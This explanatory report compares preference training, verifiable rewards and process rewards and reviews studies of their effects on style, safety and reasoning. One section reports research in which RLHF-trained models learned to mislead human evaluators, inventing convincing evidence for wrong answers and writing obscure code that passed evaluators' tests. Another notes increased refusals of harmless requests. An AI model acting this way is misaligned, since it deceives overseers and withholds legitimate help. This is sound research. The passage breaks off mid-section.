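# Why preference-based training improves style and safety more than multi-step reasoning

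## What do preference training, outcome rewards and process rewards mean?

Preference-based training adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers first train a large neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast amount of text, most of it from the web. In a second phase, post-training, they train the model to answer questions, keep to a readable format and decline dangerous requests. Preference-based training is part of this second phase. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT in 2022, and most leading chat models since then have used some version of it.

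Preference training usually changes a model's tone, layout and refusals more than its ability to reach a correct conclusion through a long chain of reasoning. People can easily mistake the cause, because developers run the same few algorithms on very different kinds of reward.

### From a base model to an assistant

The first phase produces a base model, which only continues text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Both models had the fact, but post-training changed the text around it.

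The rest of this report uses two requests as examples. The first is a word problem from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. How many does each person eat? The solution takes three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies each. The second request comes from a user who wants to read a neighbour's email without her knowing. A base model might solve the cookie problem, or it might write another exercise as if continuing a worksheet. It might continue the email request as a forum thread, with replies.

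Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the example answer, $y_{<t}$ is everything before that position, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns to the token. The loss is small when the model assigns the example answer a high probability. For the cookie problem, the example answer is a written solution, and the model is trained to imitate "96" like any other token. For the email request, it is a written refusal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, had about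 13,000 training prompts at this stage. SFT gives the model answers to copy but doesn't show it what a worse answer would look like.

### Rewards from preference judgements

Comparisons fill that gap. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a pair for the email request, one answer might explain how to get in and the other might refuse. Which one wins depends on the raters' instructions. OpenAI told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. For the cookie problem, a rater might have to choose between a curt, correct solution and a warm, well-formatted one with an error in the middle.

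Developers then train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single score, on the pairs. The standard recipe comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which makes the probability that one answer beats another depend on the difference between their scores. For each pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the one that lost, $r_\phi$ is the score from a reward model with parameters $\phi$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the winner scores 2 and the loser 1, the reward model puts the chance of that verdict at 73%, and the loss is 0.31. Had the scores been the other way round, the loss would be 1.31. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A high score therefore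 means that raters would probably favour this answer over others to the same prompt. Correctness enters the formula only so far as raters noticed it and cared.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this score as its reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

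The left-hand term is the average score of answers that the model itself writes to the training prompts. On the right, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model, and the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model in training has moved from that copy. $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards answers unlike any that the reward model saw in training, for which its scores are unreliable, or settle on one high-scoring answer and repeat it.

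An algorithm still has to do the maximising, and for InstructGPT that was proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes an answer and the reward model scores it. Another network, the value function, predicts at each token how much reward to expect. The difference between what happened and what the value function predicted is the advantage $A$. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, by maximising

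$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function holds $\rho$ within a narrow band around 1, whose half-width is $\varepsilon$, so a single batch of answers cannot push the model very far. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a later relative, drops the value function and compares several answers to the same prompt instead.

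Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the model that maximises the RLHF objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the extra term cancels when one subtracts their rewards. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss gives

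$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

$g(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely answer $y$ has become since training began. The loss falls as $g$ for the preferred answer rises relative to $g$ for the other answer. The loss constrains only the gap between the two, which can cause trouble on reasoning problems. DPO also trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, whereas PPO is on-policy, meaning that it updates the model on answers the model has just produced.

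### Rewards from a check

For the cookie problem nobody needs to be asked which answer is nicer. A program can pick out the final number and compare it with 6. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does this. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, introduced the name for a last training stage in which they kept the RLHF objective, put a check where the reward model had been, and ran PPO as before. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) writes the check as a function:

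$$\psi(x, y, y_{\text{ref}}) = \begin{cases} \gamma & \text{if } y \text{ is equivalent to } y_{\text{ref}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In this formula, $y_{\text{ref}}$ is the known answer and $\gamma$ is a fixed positive reward. A test suite can replace the known answer for computer code, and a proof checker can do so for formal mathematics. This kind of reward is attractive because style doesn't affect it. A warm, well-formatted solution that ends in the wrong answer, 5, gets zero.

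The email request has no such check. Searching the response for "I can't help with that" would not be enough, because a refusal can contain the phrase and still be rude, evasive or misplaced. Good manners and sound refusals are largely matters of judgement, which is why developers turned to preference data for them.

### One reward at the end, or one for each step

Where a reward comes from and when it arrives are separate choices, though people often confuse them. An outcome reward is a single reward for the whole response. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that in RLVR, every token of a correct response gets the same reward, whether or not it helped produce the answer. Suppose a model solves the cookie problem by adding the four batches to the two dozen to get 4 + 2 = 6. The reasoning makes no sense, but the response gets the full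 reward because the final answer is correct. Similarly, when Cobbe and colleagues labelled solutions by final answer alone, some with flawed reasoning counted as correct.

A process reward scores each step of the reasoning. It usually comes from a process reward model (PRM), which developers train on solutions with a label at the end of every step. With two labels, right and wrong, a common loss for one solution is

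$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big[z_i \log q_i + (1 - z_i)\log(1 - q_i)\big]$$

where $K$ is the number of steps, $z_i$ is 1 if step $i$ is correct and 0 if it is not, and $q_i$ is the probability of correctness that the PRM gives to that step after reading the problem and the earlier steps. A good PRM would mark down 4 + 2 = 6. It would also give some credit to a solution that correctly finds eight dozen and only then miscalculates 8 × 12, which an outcome reward treats as a total failure.

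Ordinary RLHF belongs with the outcome rewards. InstructGPT's reward model scored the finished response, and that ended the episode. The KL penalty applied at every token and PPO's value function spread the final score back over the text, but neither of them carried any further verdict on the individual steps. The two choices together give four combinations:

| Source of the reward | Once, for the whole response | At each step |
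|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | RLHF (DPO uses the same kind of comparison, without an explicit reward) | Training against a PRM that learned from people's step labels |
| Automatic check | RLVR on final answers or test results | Training on a program's check of each calculation or proof step |

RLHF and RLVR both give the reward only after the model finishes its response, so this timing cannot by itself explain why RLVR improves reasoning more.

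The table simplifies what happens in practice. People who label steps usually judge whether each step is correct, not which of two answers they prefer. A PRM can also learn from labels generated by a program, but it is still a learned scorer that can make mistakes. The loss function doesn't reliably show what kind of signal a reward model learned from. Lambert describes reward models whose developers used the pairwise loss but picked the winner of each pair by checking the answers, so the models look like preference models even though their training signal comes from a check. An "outcome reward model" is a network that predicts whether a response will turn out correct, not the outcome reward itself. The algorithm doesn't identify the type of reward either, since InstructGPT's RLHF and Tülu 3's RLVR both used PPO.

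### How researchers measure the difference

Four benchmarks recur in this literature:

- GSM8K tests arithmetic reasoning with 8,500 grade-school word problems of two to eight steps, Beth's cookies among them.
- MATH tests harder problem-solving with 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, and *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) scores them by exact match on the final answer.
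- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, tests school students on difficult competition problems, and *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) lists it among the contests that supplied MATH.
- AlpacaEval tests how often a judge, itself a language model, prefers a model's answers to a baseline model's on 805 everyday instructions.

AlpacaEval results need careful interpretation because the benchmark scores models by preference, which is very close to what preference training optimises. Its judge is also biased towards longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that one GPT-4 model's win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3% when they asked it for detailed answers instead of concise ones. They fitted a statistical correction that estimates the verdict for answers of equal length, which narrowed the range to between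 41.9% and 51.6%.

Reasoning scores depend on the number of attempts. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Take a problem that a model gets right in 2% of its attempts. The chance that 64 independent attempts all fail is $0.98^{64}$, or about 27.4%, so at least one succeeds a little over 72.5% of the time. To estimate pass@k from data, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw $n$ attempts per problem (they used 200), count the $c$ correct ones, and average over problems

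$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. One of their models solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems in one attempt and 77.5% within 100 attempts. A rise in pass@1 can therefore mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally.

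### The question

Tülu 3 405B shows the pattern in a single model, which Lambert and colleagues tested after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 30.4 to 49.8 with DPO, then to 51.4 with RLVR. Its MATH score fell from 63.4 to 59.9 with DPO, then rose to 67.3 with RLVR. Other results fit the pattern less well. GSM8K rose slightly at both stages, and the average over six safety tests fell from 87.7 to 85.5 with DPO, so preference training does not always improve safety.

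This report's claim is that preference judgements, as a source of reward, improve multi-step reasoning less than they improve style and safety. The claim does not extend to reinforcement learning in general, since Tülu 3's RLVR stage is reinforcement learning and it raised the MATH score. We can't tell from Tülu 3 what caused that gain. The source of the reward changed between the DPO and RLVR stages, but so did the algorithm, the prompts and whether the model learned from its own fresh answers, and any one of these changes could have raised the score.

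## How much does preference training improve style, safety and reasoning?

Tülu 3 405B is only one model and might not be typical, so measuring the gap requires studies that test several abilities in the same model before and after preference training. In the published studies, which date from 2023 to late 2026, style usually improves more than reasoning, but reasoning improves far more in newer models than it did in older ones. Preference training contributes less to safety than its reputation suggests.

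### One model and fourteen preference datasets

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the most systematic of the early tests in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They used DPO to train 14 copies of Tülu 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter SFT model built on Meta's Llama 2, each on a different preference dataset. They then tested every resulting model on 11 benchmarks in six groups. They measured reasoning with GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks. For truthfulness they used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and for factuality they used MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects. The instruction-following group combined two versions of AlpacaEval with IFEval, where a program checks whether the answer obeys explicit constraints.

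The preferences in the 14 datasets came from human annotators, votes on web forums, or ratings by a language model. The best dataset was a version of UltraFeedback, in which a model rates each answer separately for qualities such as helpfulness and the ratings are averaged. The last column of the table shows the average change from SFT across all the datasets.

| Ability | Llama 2 13B base | After SFT | After DPO on UltraFeedback | Mean change over 14 datasets |
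|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 32.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | +4.8 |
| Instruction following | – | 44.2 | 52.8 | +3.0 |
| Reasoning | 37.0 | 47.8 | 50.9 | +0.5 |
| Coding | 30.7 | 45.1 | 45.9 | −1.2 |
| Factuality | 52.0 | 55.4 | 55.3 | −0.05 |
| Safety | 32.7 | 91.8 | 91.9 | −4.3 |

With UltraFeedback, truthfulness rose by 12.7 points, instruction following by 8.6 and reasoning by 3.1. Reasoning barely changed with a typical dataset, and six of the 14 datasets lowered it. Factuality stayed within a point of the SFT model's score with every dataset, so the truthfulness gain probably doesn't come from new knowledge. PRM800k, the smallest dataset, contains people's labels on solutions to mathematics problems, and it had nearly the opposite of the usual effect. It raised reasoning to 49.7 and slightly lowered truthfulness and instruction following.

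Ivison and colleagues then repeated five of the runs with PPO, using the same preference data to train a reward model. PPO scored 1.3 points higher than DPO on reasoning and 2.9 higher on coding, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness and almost the same on instruction following. More than four-fifths of the reasoning gain comes from one dataset, Nectar, where PPO scored 51.2 and DPO 45.8. On another dataset, DPO scored higher. The PPO models were also far more likely to write out their working on a mathematics problem, even without an example to copy, and the researchers suspect this explains the gain.

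The size of the reward model mattered more for mathematics than for anything else. The SFT model scored 46.0 on GSM8K. PPO raised this to 53.0 with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and to 58.0 with a 70-billion-parameter one. On the newer AlpacaEval, the larger reward model added only 0.6 points. Also taking training prompts from GSM8K's own training set raised the GSM8K score to 62. PPO used only a reward model's scores on those problems, not their answers, so a reward learned from judgements can improve arithmetic reasoning a good deal if the scorer is strong and the prompts resemble the test.

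With longer training, AlpacaEval scores kept improving, but GSM8K and IFEval scores began to drop. The gap also widened in a repeat on Meta's newer Llama 3 8B. DPO raised truthfulness from 59.2 to 71.4 and instruction following from 42.6 to 50.4, but it lowered reasoning from 58.6 to 56.2. PPO with the large reward model brought reasoning to 60.8.

### GPT-4's exams before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had made a similar comparison a year earlier. It gives scores for the base model and the RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, including the law school admission test, three sommelier exams and the AMC mathematics contests. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams comes mainly from pretraining.

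Scores on individual exams moved a lot in both directions. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, and AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Many of these exams are short, so chance can account for much of the movement. The AMC 12 has 25 questions, so its rise from 20% to 32% amounts to three more correct answers. Six of the exams test mathematics or statistics, with a total of 233 multiple-choice questions. Based on their percentage scores, the base model and the RLHF model each answered 142 of these correctly.

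OpenAI showed both the base model and the RLHF model worked examples and had them write an explanation before choosing an answer, so the base model didn't lose marks for failing to act like an assistant. OpenAI made no such comparison on free-response questions, because the RLHF model's skill at following instructions would have helped it. The result therefore covers multiple-choice problems that take a few steps and has little bearing on long derivations. RLHF did greatly improve GPT-4's TruthfulQA score, but it also made the model's stated probabilities a worse guide to how often it was right.

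Other developers reported results ranging from large gains to losses. A 2024 newsletter essay, Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, quotes two of them. Meta wrote that preference training with PPO and DPO had "greatly improved" Llama 3's reasoning and coding. It explained that the model could sometimes produce a correct chain of reasoning but could not select it, and that training on preference rankings taught it to do so. The developers of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote that DPO had improved human preference ratings but degraded benchmark results. The essay gives no stage-by-stage scores for either claim, so the two statements show disagreement but do little to resolve it.

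### A smaller gap in newer models

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, provides much better evidence because its developers released the model from every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report these scores for Think 7B, a version that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
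| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

The final stage is reinforcement learning, which mostly uses verifiable rewards but relies on a language model's scores for ordinary chat. DPO added 6.7 points on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, and 5.1 on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics contest. It added even more on LiveCodeBench, while scores on IFEval and MATH slipped. The gains on AlpacaEval and AIME were similar, whereas in Tülu 2 the gain on instruction following had been almost three times the gain on reasoning.

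DPO had a far larger effect on the Instruct version of Olmo 3, which answers without a long chain of reasoning. At 7 billion parameters, its score rose from 65.1 to 79.6 on MATH, from 7.2 to 20.4 on AIME 2025 and from 21.8 to 43.3 on AlpacaEval, while safety hardly changed. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 12 points on MATH, 15 on AIME 2025 and 27.5 on AlpacaEval. Style still improved most, but the reasoning gains were also large.

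Ettinger and colleagues also ran the reinforcement learning stage directly after SFT, without DPO. The Think 7B SFT model averaged 70.1 on ten benchmarks. DPO alone raised the average to 72.7, 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning alone raised it to 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 74.1. These figures come from single runs, so DPO's lead over reinforcement learning alone may not hold. DPO also raised pass@k on AIME for up to 32 attempts, so it did more than make the model's occasional successes more frequent.

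These results are hard to credit to preference judgements, however. For the Think model, the developers used DPO on pairs of answers, one from a strong model and one from a much weaker model, without asking anyone which was better. The training signal was the known difference in ability between the two models. Olmo 3 Think is therefore better evidence of what DPO can do with well-chosen pairs than of what models can learn from raters' opinions.

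Apertus 1.5, a Swiss family of open models, is a cleaner test of judgements. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, ran SFT first, then RLVR, and only then DPO. They used an on-policy form of DPO in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, a second language model scores them for helpfulness, and the best and worst become a pair. The 70-billion-parameter model first went through ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset, whose answers a judge model had also scored. The preference stage changed the average score in each area as follows:

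| Area | Apertus 1.5 8B | Apertus 1.5 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | +8.7 | +25.9 |
| Mathematics | +4.1 | +4.8 |
| Reasoning | +2.6 | +2.7 |
| Safety | +3.9 | +5.4 |

Chat improved twice as much as mathematics in the small model and five times as much in the large one. This fits the earlier pattern, except that mathematics also improved clearly. On MATH, the preference stage, DPO, added about as many points as RLVR. The large model rose from 38.0 to 45.8 with RLVR and then to 52.8 with DPO, and the small one rose from 35.2 to 39.7 and then to 44.6.

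This doesn't show that training on judged preferences works as well as training on checked answers. The reinforcement learning run was short, at 180 steps for the large model and 480 for the small one, and the small model's scores were still rising when it ended. Some of the large model's gain may also come from fixing degenerate outputs, which fell from 10.6% before the preference stage to 3.3% after it. The large model's scores also dropped on some reasoning tests, from 75.2 to 66.7 on BIG-Bench Hard and from 87.1 to 83.3 on a cleaned-up GSM8K that the developers had kept out of their development tests.

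Preference judgements taught a model to follow instructions about as well as automatic constraint checkers did. Starting from the same 8B SFT model, which scored 80.2 on IFEval, on-policy DPO reached 86.1 and reinforcement learning with constraint checkers reached 85.8. DPO on a fixed dataset scored 80.0. A judge can see fairly easily whether an answer kept to the requested format, so here a judgement and a check may carry much the same information.

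### Safety depends on SFT and on the raters

In Ivison and colleagues' table, SFT raised the safety score from 32.7 to 91.8, which left little room for preference training to improve it. Preference training on 12 of the 14 datasets kept the score between 89.5 and 93.1. The other two datasets were collections of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. Training on the 2023 votes cut the score to 67.3, and training on the 2024 votes cut it to 58.1. PPO on the 2023 votes lowered it less, to 79.4. The researchers infer that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers.

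An outside test of Olmo 3 also found that most of the safety gain came from SFT. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave the 7B models from each training stage two sets of harmful requests and had another language model judge the answers. On one set, SORRY-Bench, the base model answered unsafely 39.0% of the time. SFT cut this to 3.0% in the Instruct model and 8.9% in the Think model. DPO raised both rates, and the last stage lowered them to 3.9% for Instruct and 7.6% for Think. The rise in the Think model after DPO conflicts with Ettinger and colleagues' own safety average, which improved slightly at that stage. The two teams used different tests, and a change of one or two points can easily reverse from one set of requests to another.

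Preference training can fail to make a model safer if the model hasn't first been trained to refuse. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes three attempts to use DPO before any SFT on safety examples. None stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the model learned to separate preferred from rejected answers almost perfectly on its training pairs, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The developers blame the model's strong tendency to comply and the small dataset.

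Preference training improves safety when the preference data target it and earlier training stages have left room for improvement. Interconnects describes the usual method, in which the preferred response is a refusal if the request is dangerous, but not if it only sounds dangerous, such as a question about killing a Python process. In Apertus 1.5, most of the safety improvement came at the preference stage. The large model's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, rose from 68.1 to 80.5. Both models also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so higher safety scores may partly reflect plain caution.

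OpenAI reports that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, but this figure doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. It compares two different models, not one model before and after RLHF. The reward for refusing also came partly from rules, because OpenAI added a second reward to the preference-trained one, based on GPT-4 classifying each answer against a written rubric, for example as a refusal in the desired style or as disallowed content.

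### What distorts the comparison

The bias towards long answers that Dubois and colleagues measured in AlpacaEval can affect both training and evaluation. A model such as GPT-4 often picks the winners in preference data, and an Interconnects essay points out that it favours long answers and answers written in its own style. A similar model then scores the trained model. The essay mentions papers in which models with 7 billion parameters appeared to beat GPT-4 on such tests, and describes that result as meaningless.

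Longer answers can raise a style score without being any better. In the preference stage, Apertus 1.5 70B's average chat answer grew from 253 to 495 tokens, and its AlpacaEval score rose from 25.9 to 59.4. Some of the extra length was welcome, since reinforcement learning had made the answers very short, but it is unclear how much of the 33-point gain came from better content. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues limited this length bias by discarding chat pairs whose two answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. They also note that longer answers help on reasoning tasks, where the added text can hold intermediate steps, so extra length can produce a real improvement in mathematics.

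A score near its maximum also hides differences. DPO lowered Olmo 3 Think 7B's MATH score by two points from 94.4 after SFT, but raised Olmo 3 Instruct 7B's by 14.5 points from 65.1. One way to allow for this is to divide each gain by the distance left to 100. The best DPO run in Ivison and colleagues' study closed 29% of that distance on truthfulness, 15% on instruction following, 6% on reasoning and 1% on safety. For Olmo 3 Think 7B, DPO closed 12% on both AlpacaEval and AIME 2025, so style and reasoning improved equally by this measure. The measure is crude because 100 means something different on each test. On AlpacaEval, for example, a score of 50 already means a draw with the baseline model.

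Small differences in scores could be due to chance. Ettinger and colleagues repeated their tests on 14 models and found that a model's score typically had a standard deviation of 1.2 points on AlpacaEval, 0.5 on AIME 2024 (averaged over 32 attempts), and 0.25 on MATH. DPO's five-point gains on AIME are much larger than this variation. The reinforcement learning stage that followed added only 1.5 points to Think 7B's AlpacaEval score, which could be chance.

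Reasoning scores depend partly on style, because a grading program has to find the final answer before it can mark it. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports an extreme case in which forty steps of reinforcement learning raised a model's MATH score from 48.7 to 84.8. The model's developers attribute the rise partly to better solutions and partly to the model giving a final answer more often. Xu and colleagues warn that tight length limits cause similar errors by cutting off long solutions before the answer appears. Preference training that only taught a model to finish and state its answer clearly would therefore raise its reasoning score.

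The content of the preference data could also explain why reasoning gained so little in the older studies. Interconnects reported in 2024 that public preference datasets for reasoning were scarce, which is consistent with the PRM800k result. But a shortage of mathematics can't be the whole explanation. Mathematics made up just under 10% of the prompts in Olmo 3 Think's preference data, and its AIME score still rose by five points. When Ivison and colleagues added thousands of mathematics and coding prompts to their PPO training with the large reward model, GSM8K fell from 58.0 to 56.5. When they instead trained that reward model on a broader mixture that included PRM800k, GSM8K was 51.5, perhaps because the mixture also contained noisy forum data. The larger reward model, trained on the same UltraFeedback judgements as the smaller one, did more for GSM8K than either change. This suggests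 that GSM8K scores were limited more by the reward model's ability to recognise a good solution than by the amount of mathematics it had seen.

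## Can raters and reward models recognise correct reasoning?

In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, the larger reward model improved GSM8K performance more than extra mathematics data did. This suggests that the gap exists because people and reward models judge some qualities of an answer much better than others. A rater who compares two replies to the email request can usually see from the first sentence which one refuses, and tone and layout are just as visible. A dropped minus sign in step 14 of a twenty-step derivation is harder to spot, because the other steps can look exactly as they would in a correct solution. The rater will find the mistake only by redoing the algebra up to that point. A rater who doesn't do so has to choose on other grounds, such as which solution reads more clearly or sounds more confident. The resulting reward reflects presentation much more than correctness,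 and it favours wrong solutions if they happen to be better presented.

### How much a judge's accuracy matters

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 40% of the time. It writes two answers independently, and a judge picks the one that looks better. Both answers are right 16% of the time and both are wrong 36% of the time, and in those cases the judge's choice doesn't affect accuracy. In the remaining 48%, exactly one answer is right. If the judge picks the right answer in 55% of these pairs, the accuracy of the chosen answers is 0.16 + 0.48 × 0.55, or 42.4%. If the judge picks it in 95% of them, accuracy is 61.6%.

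For a model that is right with probability $q$ and a judge that is right about mixed pairs with probability $p$, the gain over a single answer is

$$q^2 + 2q(1-q)\,p - q \;=\; 2q(1-q)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The gain is proportional to how far the judge's accuracy exceeds 50%. A judge with 95% accuracy therefore produces nine times the gain of one with 55% accuracy, and a judge below 50% does harm.

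Preference training uses the same choices, so with the 55% judge, 45 of every 100 mixed pairs teach the model to prefer the wrong answer. Random mistakes, such as those caused by inattention, partly cancel out, so a large enough dataset can still yield a useful signal. But if raters regularly favour the more confident of two solutions, their mistakes don't cancel out, and more data will only teach the model to fool them by sounding confident.

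### Training a model on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. The first used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The second used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

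The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models, all with PPO. For the reading task they tried two reward models. One learned from human verdicts, given without a time limit, on the same kind of answers and arguments. The other learned from general Chatbot Arena votes. Programming had no large collection of human verdicts, so the researchers simulated them using a pilot study in which evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The training reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

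People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the reading answers; they had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, and they had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Percentages before and after RLHF | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
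|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts by evaluators | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The largest changes were in the last row, which covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The share of these wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on APPS. On QuALITY with that reward, evaluators' verdicts on the trained model were less accurate than chance.

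Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, so the result wasn't caused by a few people who were easily misled.

The models' mistakes were harder to see after training. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. After training, it argued consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same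 problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded true correctness, meaning the right choice on QuALITY or a pass on every unit test on APPS. This time correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers grew far less than in the main experiment. On the reading task, the reward covered only the choice of answer, so the arguments were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

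The control also used PPO with one reward at the end of the response. So PPO could improve reasoning on these tasks, and the failure in the main experiment came from what the reward measured. This comparison isolates the cause better than the one between Tülu 3's DPO and RLVR stages, where several things changed at once.

The programming result is more about automatic checks than preference judgements. The check was whether the code passed two easy tests, and the model exploited the cases they missed. A check that covers too little can fail in the same way as a hurried rater, so replacing people with a program helps only if the program tests enough.

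The reading result has a different weakness, which is that the model may not have seen the full passages. The average passage is longer than the 4,096 tokens that Llama 2, the underlying model, can take in, and the listed training inputs include only the question and the answer options. Some of the model's arguments quote the passage, so it must have seen at least parts of some texts. But if it often lacked the text it needed, persuasion was an easier way to earn reward than finding the answer, and the experiment may exaggerate what happens when a model has everything it needs. The control run shows that the model could still become more accurate.

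### Reward models and subtle errors

In most preference training, a reward model scores the answers. Errors can enter when raters choose between answers and again when the reward model generalises from those choices. To measure the reward model's errors, researchers give it a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt and count how often it scores the right one higher.

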